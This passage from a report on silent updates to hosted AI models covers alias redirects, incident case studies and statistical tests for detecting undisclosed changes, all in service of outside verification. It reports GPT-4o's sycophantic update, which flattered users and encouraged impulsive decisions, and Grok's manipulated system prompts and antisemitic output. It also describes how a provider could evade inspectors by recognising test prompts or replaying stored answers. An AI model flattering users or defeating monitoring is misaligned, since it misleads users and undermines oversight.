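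| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | May 6, 2025 | gemini-2.5-pro | June 26, 2025 | 21 days |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | November 18, 2025 | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | March 9, 2026 | 11 days for the shutdown, none for the redirect |
| gemini-3.5-flash | May 19, 2026 | gemini-3.6-flash | October 8, 2026 | None |
| gemini-3.7-flash | August 13, 2026 | gemini-3.8-flash | October 8, 2026 | None |
| gemini-2.5-pro | June 17, 2025 | gemini-3.8-flash | December 1, 2026 | 29 days |
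| gemini-2.5-flash | June 17, 2025 | gemini-3.5-flash-lite | December 1, 2026 | 29 days |
| gemini-omni-1.1-flash | August 27, 2026 | gemini-omni-1.2-flash | December 3, 2026 | 28 days |
| gemini-4-argon | October 13, 2026 | gemini-4-carbon | December 15, 2026 (planned) | 14 days |

In September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, citing capacity. It wasn't retiring the models at that point, but 45 days later it announced redirects for gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash. Requests for gemini-2.5-pro now go to a model from the cheaper Flash line. That model rejects some settings the old one accepted, so some customers will have to rewrite their programs to keep them working.

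These redirects are less bad for an inspector than they might be, because Gemini 3.8 Flash had already been public for 36 days when Google sent the 3.7 traffic to it. But after the redirect, an inspector could no longer check an old result on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had been available under its own name for only 56 days.

### New weights behind a product name

The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT users saw only the name GPT-4o before, during and after the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what went wrong.

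OpenAI had already made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching the model in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, including reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new model was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

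OpenAI's standard evaluations before release showed no problems, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it decided to rely on the trial results.

The update reached users on April 24 and 25. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI had concluded from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with an altered prompt, and the old model again. Outside testers would have had to record the date, and perhaps the hour, for their results to be of much use. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy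 in GPT‑4o*, put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million.

OpenAI admitted that it hadn't proactively announced the update, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, including those that seemed subtle, to explain each update's known limitations, and to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a release. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the most significant promise was that users would finally get release notes. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user also wanted a simple list of changes before each update and the option to delay or decline it, neither of which OpenAI promised.

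OpenAI's API changelog allows only a partial check of whether the company has kept its promise, since it covers the service for developers and not every change to ChatGPT. Between February 10 and November 24, 2026, OpenAI logged nine occasions on which it released or redirected an API name that points to the model then in ChatGPT. That is a clear improvement on April 2025, when users had to work out that the model had changed. Most of the nine entries link to further information, but none lists the known limitations that OpenAI had promised to explain.

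OpenAI did more when it moved several aliases for audio and video models on January 13, 2026. It named the new snapshot behind each alias and gave the dated name that customers could use to stay on the old version. The new audio snapshots had already been available for 29 days. Customers who use the chat alias have no such option to stay on an old version. OpenAI presents that alias as a way to try the latest improvements and recommends other models for finished products. This is a fair warning to developers, but people who use ChatGPT itself can't act on it.

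### Changes around the weights

A company can change a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Three incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, users got Grok to display its instructions, which told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company reversed it.

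On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects. Its name and account had not changed, and xAI had announced nothing, but the replies were so strange that people noticed within hours. The next day, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorization, in breach of its policies. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

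These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologized and traced the behavior to an update, active for 16 hours, in the code that fed instructions to the bot. It said the underlying language model was not the cause. If that is right, a list of model weights would not have shown the change. A published prompt helps more, but only if it includes every instruction the bot receives, which outsiders cannot confirm.

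For several weeks in August and early September 2025, customers complained that Claude had become worse. On September 17, Anthropic published a postmortem that attributed the decline to three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first, which began on August 5, initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third interfered with how some servers chose the next token.

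Customers were requesting the same models under the same names throughout. The routing also tended to send a customer back to the same type of server, so two people testing Claude Sonnet 4 on the same afternoon could have got noticeably different results. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. It promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. These would probably catch such faults sooner, but Anthropic didn't promise to publish the results.

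OpenAI's repairs to image handling were smaller. It released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, and eight days later it fixed what it called a small bug in the software that converts images into a form the model can use. It told customers that they didn't need to do anything. That September it fixed a bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that was serious enough for it to recommend new evaluations. Earlier in the year, 24 days after releasing an image generator, it had found that the generator was ignoring a quality setting. OpenAI logged each repair on the day it made it. Two weeks' advance notice would have helped nobody, because a company should fix a bug as soon as it can.

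Repairs still matter to a safety inspector because they can raise a model's abilities. Suppose an inspector had tested in the first days after release whether GPT-6 Sol could help someone interpret photographs of laboratory equipment. Because of the bug, the model would have seemed less capable than it was a week later. OpenAI's entry gave enough detail for the inspector to see that there was good reason to repeat this test but little reason to repeat one that used only text.

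The company has also logged a change to its serving software that was meant to leave behavior unchanged. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 and a coding variant about 40% faster and stated that the weights were the same. This disclosure was useful, but customers had to trust that it was accurate.

Some providers route requests to another model for safety reasons. In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering. Later that month, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that replies to emotional messages were coming from a different model. The head of ChatGPT explained that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Many users objected that they had paid for a particular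 model and were adults who could decide for themselves.

There is a reasonable case for routing someone in distress to the model that handles such conversations best, but the routing complicates testing. A tester who asks GPT-4o a hundred harmless questions and a hundred about self-harm may be testing two models, and the second set of results would reflect the router's choice as much as GPT-4o's behavior. There was advance notice in general terms, but it included neither the date the routing would start nor the exact messages that would trigger it.

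### What the cases leave out

All of these cases are public because a customer noticed a change, the company admitted it, or both. They can't show how often behavior changes without notice, because nobody outside the companies knows how many changes went unnoticed. They also don't allow a fair comparison between companies. Google appears so often partly because it logs its redirects and runs a public forum where customers can complain about them, so a company that did neither would have fewer known cases.

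Customers notice breakdowns much faster than changes in behavior. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers report that the model suddenly began returning errors, although Google had listed a shutdown date of October 16, 2026. One had based a bachelor's thesis on the model, and several said their products were offline. They found each other on the forum almost immediately, and the model was working again before the discussion ended. By contrast, the customer who thought they were still using the March 2025 model had received normal-looking answers for weeks.

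The amount of protest is also a poor measure of a change's importance. The October 2026 redirects affected models that Google had recommended for finished products, while the May 2025 redirects affected only a preview. Yet in mid-October, a list of recent threads on Google's developer forum showed only 38 views for a discussion of the Gemini 3.7 Flash retirement. Customers may have minded less because the replacement was better, or because by then they expected to be redirected.

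Many complaints are also impossible to confirm. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Became Dramatically Worse*, a post from July 2026, accused Google of degrading that model on the day it released a newer one. The post describes misunderstood instructions and faulty function calls, but does not compare answers from before and after. Google might have changed something, the servers might have been overloaded, or the writer might have started to notice old faults.

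In *Prepaid credits depleted ~10x faster than expected*, a customer reports that about 47,800 short requests to gemini-flash-latest cost $220 to $250 in late July 2026, against a budget of about $21. The customer attributes this to Google moving the alias to Gemini 3.6 Flash around July 21, which they say brought higher prices and extra hidden reasoning. Google released that model on July 21, and its changelog has no entry for moving the alias to it, so this may well have been a silent update. But the changelog also shows that the alias had pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash since May, and 3.6 Flash was cheaper than 3.5 Flash. Unless the May entry is wrong, the July move can't explain the higher token prices.

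Complaints are also less likely to reveal updates that make a model less safe. Customers protest when a model refuses more, costs more or writes worse. If an update made a model more willing to explain how to culture a pathogen, most customers would never ask about it, and the few who did might be pleased with the answer. Within days, Darcy's users ran into a filter that had become too strict, but one that had become too loose could have gone unreported for much longer.

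## Measurements of drift and of undeclared changes

Researchers have measured changes in hosted models since at least 2023, so outsiders no longer have to wait for customers to complain. The best-known early study compared two versions that OpenAI itself had labeled as different. Later methods look for changes behind a single name, and some cost less than a dollar per endpoint per year. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

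### The 2023 study of GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first draft, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users who already suspected that the model had deteriorated took the figures as confirmation.

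But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite." In most cases, neither version did the arithmetic. A typical March answer listed the divisors to try, then gave a conclusion without trying them.

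Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the enlarged set, GPT-4's accuracy was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to what it would have got by always answering "composite". The March version did much better than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, probably because the new composites were easier. Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes above 30.

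Most of the remaining gap came from an instruction to think step by step. With it, the March version's answers averaged 638 characters and the June version's about four. Without it, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which mostly come from its expensive initial training, from its behavior, which later fine-tuning can change cheaply. This distinction matters for safety tests because a model that stops showing a dangerous ability after an update may still have it, and a different prompt might bring it out.

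Chen and colleagues compared two versions that OpenAI offered through its API as separate snapshots, so the study did not find a silent update. Some later papers have missed this. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the study's finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, and describes this as happening without any version change. The drop also does not establish that the code itself got worse, because the June version tended to add text around its code and the researchers did not check whether the code was correct. The study does show how much answers can change when an alias moves between snapshots three months apart.

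### Comparing samples of text

To find an undeclared change, a tester has to compare answers collected under the same model name at different times. The answers will differ even if the model has not changed, because models generate text partly at random. A two-sample test checks whether two batches of answers differ by more than chance would explain. The tester chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

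In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin adapted this approach to language models. They asked a model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, drawn from five languages, for up to 50 tokens each. They collected about ten continuations of each passage from the endpoint under test and the same number from a trusted reference. They compared two continuations of the same passage by counting the positions at which both had the same token.

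Their distance measure adds the average similarity within each of the two batches, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the batches. If two continuations from the same batch match in 12 positions on average, and two from different batches match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the same model had written both batches, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

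At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had compressed to lower numerical precision or modified to add a statistical watermark to their text. It almost always detected the substitution of an unrelated model. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, although the test passages had nothing to do with code. This is encouraging for outside testers, who may not know what kind of change to look for.

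In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies serving Meta's Llama models. They used the weights Meta published as the reference, at two levels of precision, and counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both. Eleven of the 31 did, including every endpoint from Perplexity. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than $1. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

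Closed models such as GPT or Claude have no published weights to use as a reference, so a tester can only compare an endpoint's answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change since the first measurement, but it can't show that the model first measured was the one the company had evaluated. Some other tests require the weights. For example, the rank-based uniformity test typically draws 100 answers from a local copy of the model for each answer from the API, according to *DiFR* (2025).

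### Tracking log probabilities

The text of an answer shows which tokens a model chose, while logprobs also show how likely the alternatives were. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) built a test that repeatedly sends the prompt "x", requests one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most likely candidates for that token. Providers that support logprobs return them for between 5 and 20 candidates.

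Logprobs fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches of varying size, which affects rounding, and two identical requests may run on different hardware. The test therefore compares averages:

1. Collect N responses from each of two periods.
2. List every token that appears in any of them. If a token is missing from a response, assign it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value can't be higher.
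3. Average each token's logprob within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all tokens.

The result is the statistic S. If there are n tokens, with averages a₁ to aₙ in the first period and b₁ to bₙ in the second, then

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce an S this large. The tester pools all 2N responses, shuffles them into two new groups of N, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the period a response came from makes no difference, so many shuffles should give an S at least as large as the original. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do, and a small p-value is evidence of a change.

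Here is an example with two tokens and three responses on each day.

| | Logprobs of token A | Average | Logprobs of token B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22 | −1.20 |
| Friday | −0.61, −0.59, −0.60 | −0.60 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98 | −1.00 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for token A and 0.20 for token B, so S = 0.15. Swapping the first response from Monday with the first from Friday reduces S to about 0.05. There are 20 ways to split six responses into a first and second group of three, and only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S of 0.15. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is weak evidence even though the two days clearly look different. With ten responses on each day there are 184,756 splits, and if again only those two gave an S as large as the original, the p-value would be about 0.001%.

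To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning on as little as one example, deleting some of the weights, or adding random noise. They scored each method by its AUC, which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Logprob tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The small lead over the algebra questions could be due to chance, but logprob tracking is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, collecting one response per prompt every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with logprobs, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with Gao's method. Each test compares ten earlier responses per prompt with ten later ones, but even collecting ten new logprob responses per prompt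 every hour would cost only about $1.40 a year.

The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months, and they found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. In the table, "endpoint-years" is the total monitoring time across a provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
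| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because anyone can download the original. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The paper treats the changes as undisclosed, but its results include no date-by-date comparison with the providers' changelogs, so some may have been announced.

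The lack of detected changes at OpenAI's endpoints is reassuring about pinned identifiers, since those endpoints included the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which showed no change between June and December 2025. But the monitoring covered only 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes occur independently, a true rate of 0.43 per endpoint per year would still produce no detections about 5% of the time. The alarm also ignored small shifts. It required an S above 1.0, which means that the listed tokens' probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the example above, with an S of 0.15, would not have triggered it.

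*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) claims that the same OpenAI snapshot did change between May and June 2026. The researchers used the snapshot to evaluate AI agents that adapt to feedback, and measured how strongly its evaluations were linked to the agents' preferences. This measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

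Random variation is very unlikely to account for a difference this large. But the statistics don't show whether the cause was a change in the weights, a change in the serving stack or a fault in the researchers' own software. Such a fault could produce a string of exact zeros. A record of logprobs from both months would have made the case much easier to judge.

### A method that needs no logprobs

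Most endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues checked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, and only 164 returned them. Several of the same researchers therefore developed a method that uses only the text of the answers, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. For most prompts, one token is clearly ahead, so every answer begins the same way. But for some, which the paper calls border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding decides between them, and repeated requests return both. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and then only one of them appears. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes extremely easy to detect on a tied prompt and nearly impossible on one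 with a clear leader.

The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer as border inputs. Finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the endpoints tested. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks for changes by requesting three more answers to each.

To keep costs down, the method takes only three new answers to each of five prompts and averages the differences over all five. It needs several prompts because three answers to a single prompt are not informative enough. If two tokens are equally likely and the model has not changed, all three answers will be the same token 25% of the time, which looks just like a change that broke the tie. With ten new answers, this happens only 0.2% of the time.

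On a larger set of altered open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. The best of the other text-only methods reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then used border inputs to monitor 53 mostly inexpensive commercial endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. One change matches a January 29, 2026 entry in Together AI's public changelog, which records that the company had redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model about twice the size. Two more, both involving DeepSeek-V3-0324 at other hosts, may be related to a redirect that Together AI logged for the same model six days earlier. The researchers offered no explanation for the other five.

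### False alarms

Testing every hour produces many false alarms. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run 8,760 times a year, will give about 88 false alarms per endpoint per year even if the model never changes. Across the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, that would be more than 16,000 a year. They found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that is close to the true rate, about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

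A tester can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. The paper applies it to many features of the same text, but it works equally well for many tests over time. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at or below 5%, each hourly test would need a false-alarm rate of 0.05/8,760, or about 1 in 175,000. The test would then miss more small changes, and the permutation step would need at least 175,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that low.

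Repeating the test after each alarm is usually better. If the tester collects fresh responses and counts an alarm only when a second, independent test also fails, the 88 false alarms a year fall to 0.9. A third test would reduce them to about one per century. Repeating the test adds a delay of some hours, which is acceptable for finding gaps in a changelog.

These calculations assume that an unchanged endpoint behaves consistently, but heavy traffic or a different set of graphics processors can shift its answers for an afternoon. Repeating the test an hour later would show the same shift. Both monitoring studies therefore used more cautious rules. For logprobs, the statistic had to exceed its recent average by 12 standard deviations. For border inputs, the answers had to stay different for at least four days. Such rules reduce false alarms but miss brief changes, such as a faulty system prompt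 that is in place for only 16 hours.

### What an alarm leaves open

None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. New weights, an edited system prompt, lower numerical precision and new inference software can all shift the answers. One of the changes at Chutes was probably a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text, because the decoded tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

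The size of a shift does not show whether it matters for safety. A faster inference program could change the logprobs after "x" on every request without affecting what the model refuses to do. But a company could loosen a classifier that screens only questions about pathogens, or change a router that acts only on messages about self-harm, without changing the answers to "x". One-token tests are good at detecting changes to the weights, because most such changes affect nearly every prompt a little, but they are poor at detecting changes to a component that is inactive on the test prompt.

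An inspector can measure refusals directly, but this takes many more requests. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests and an update reduces this to 90%. The inspector would need about 430 requests before the update and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate. It would be sensible to run the smaller test every hour and the refusal test after each confirmed alarm, with some refusal tests at random times to catch changes that the smaller test misses.

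Changes that affect only some requests are also easy to miss. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If each request had been equally likely to be affected, a test of ten requests would have missed the bug 92% of the time.

A provider could also cheat by recognizing test prompts and sending them to the old model, or by storing old answers and replaying them. Chauvin and colleagues think that a provider would risk more damage to its reputation from this than from an undisclosed update. This is probably right for commercial customers, but a company or government trying to evade a treaty might accept the risk. Inspectors could make cheating harder by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic and changing them often. However, they would need earlier answers to each new prompt for comparison, so they would have to collect a large private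 stock of prompts and answers on the first day.

### Which tests work on restricted models

Providers have been removing features that the cheapest tests need. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs and doesn't accept a custom temperature, which rules out logprob tracking and makes border inputs unusable in their published form. Two endpoints on Amazon's service hid the model's reasoning, so the border-input researchers couldn't see the first token the model produced. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which raised the cost of a one-token test there.

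Tests that compare ordinary answers still work. The most recent, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), is designed to catch resellers that substitute a cheaper model. It sends five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or color from a list, 50 times each. When told to choose at random, models strongly favor certain options, and the pattern differs from model to model. For each question, the test compares how often each option appears with how often it appears in 1,000 stored answers from a trusted endpoint. It then combines the five results into one p-value.

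Miao and colleagues tried their test on every pairing of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the four models they examined most closely, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048. An inspector could use the same method on a single endpoint by storing answers on the day of a safety evaluation and comparing later answers with them. But the experiments involved swaps between different models, so it's unclear how well the test would detect a modest update to the same model.

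The test also responds to changes in the serving stack. Miao and colleagues altered the system prompt or other settings without changing the model. The largest alterations, such as giving the model a persona, caused an alarm in every audit of GPT-6 Sol. Even minor ones often caused alarms for some models, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time. These are false alarms for someone trying to prove that a reseller swapped models, but a safety inspector would want to know about such changes, because a pinned identifier usually guarantees only the weights.

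Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a similar idea on a larger scale, asking 165 models in four languages for answers such as a random number or a favorite color. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time it was asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. Collecting the answers cost about $0.21 per model.

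An error rate of 7.3% is tolerable for a single check but far too high for hourly monitoring. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, and did not measure drift over several months. The study is more informative about differences between hosts. Of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, ten showed differences as large as some of those between separate models. One of the ten compared GPT-4 on Azure with GPT-4 on OpenAI's own API, so a verifier shouldn't use one host's answers as the reference for another.

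Dima and colleagues compare longer texts by features such as vocabulary and emotional tone. Their method also needs only the models' ordinary output, but they generated thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets from each model, so using it to check an endpoint every hour would be expensive. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

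| Method | What it needs from the API | Usable without logprobs or a custom temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs of the first token | No |
| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | No |
| Model equality testing | Many samples of text | Yes, but weak on small changes |
| Repeated multiple-choice questions | About 250 short answers | Yes, but unproven on small changes |
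| One-word answers | Hidden reasoning switched off | Only if the provider allows this |
| Linguistic features | Thousands of longer texts | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Benchmarks and refusal tests | Hundreds of scored answers | Yes, at a higher cost |

There is little technical reason for an inspector to work under these restrictions. A company could give the inspector's account access to logprobs without offering them to the public. Companies have some reason for caution, since researchers have used large numbers of logprobs to extract proprietary details of a model's design, but a limit on the number of requests would remove most of that risk. A single logprob per hour would reveal little about how the model works.

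### Checking a changelog against measurements

Abraham and Bucknall propose measuring the "coverage gap", the share of deployed versions that have no entry in the changelog. They note that estimating it would take continuous monitoring. The tests above could supply much of the data. A foreign verifier would start measuring each endpoint on the day of its release, confirm any alarm with fresh responses, and look for a changelog entry near the date of the change. The match with Together AI's entry of January 29 shows that this can work without the provider's help.

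A confirmed change with no entry would be good evidence that the changelog is an incomplete record of the model's behavior. It usually wouldn't show that the company had broken a promise, because most companies don't promise to log changes to their serving stacks. The company could attribute the shift to new hardware, and the verifier would have no way to check. Lambda and Nebius declined to explain their changes, so the verifier would also need some right to an explanation.

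An alarm would be much stronger evidence that a changelog omits something than the absence of alarms would be that it is complete. The verifier could have missed a small update, a filter that acts only on certain subjects, or a version with no public endpoint. A verifier could therefore use these methods to catch some omissions, but not to certify that a list of versions is complete. The risk of being caught might still make companies more careful about what they leave out.

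## What existing AI laws require when a model is updated

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 come closest to requiring update notices. Both require the developer of a very powerful model to report on it again after a large enough change, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. Neither law requires companies to announce every change in behavior. New York and Illinois have passed laws that use California's wording and take effect on January 1, 2027. China registers algorithms and AI services, and sets a deadline for amending the registration when its details change.

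### When a changed model counts as new in Europe

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk," and it presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches this threshold or the provider expects it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*.

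That notice concerns new models, so its usefulness to an inspector depends on what counts as new. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain which companies and models the rules cover. They treat the large pre-training run, the expensive first stage of training, as the start of a model's lifecycle. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider does to the model afterward belongs to the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. A company could repeat the post-training of one base model ten times and legally still have only one model.

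A different test applies to "downstream modifiers," companies that alter somebody else's model. The guidelines presume that such a company is the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁶. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach a third, and that it judges case by case whether a change in capabilities or risk is significant.

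Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to safety. A modifier can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the threshold.

Models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act. Since updates don't create new models under the guidelines, a provider could argue that it may keep updating an older model until then without meeting the new duties. This gap is closing by itself, because companies have been retiring most of the models they released before the 2025 cutoff.

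### What the EU's Code of Practice requires for an update

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detailed duties for updates. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still comply but can show it another way. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

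A signatory writes a Model Report that describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards, and justifies the company's conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The trigger for updating the report is having reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The Code gives these examples:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies or available tools have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training or more computing power per answer.
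- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evaluation methods or other developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.
- A condition that the company itself had listed as invalidating its justification has come about.

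This trigger covers much more than new weights. For example, the list includes giving a model a new tool. The Code doesn't specifically list relaxing a safety filter, but if the company had relied on that filter to justify its conclusion, relaxing it would weaken the justification, and the company would have to update the report.

When a company deliberately changes a model and the change meets the trigger, the company must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that still apply. No other law described here has such a firm rule about what a company must do before releasing an update.

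The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may still find out about an update after its release. The company must give it access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the changes to that report. If the company confirmed the report on a Monday and released the new version on Tuesday, it could send the report the following Monday, six days after the release. The company may take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and promptly receives an interim report on the main risks. For a new model, by contrast, the AI Office should normally have the report by the time the model reaches the market.

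A company's most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. Regular updates could catch a series of small changes that the company had considered immaterial one by one, but six months is long for hosted models, which companies sometimes replace within weeks.

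Each updated Model Report includes a changelog with a version number and a date. Both refer to the report, so "version 3" need not describe the third snapshot of a model. The report must also describe the versions of the model that the company offers or uses, and how their risks and safeguards differ. This is close to the list a verifier would want, although the company decides how finely to divide the versions. The report outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some warning of coming changes, but no dates.

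### Who can read the European reports

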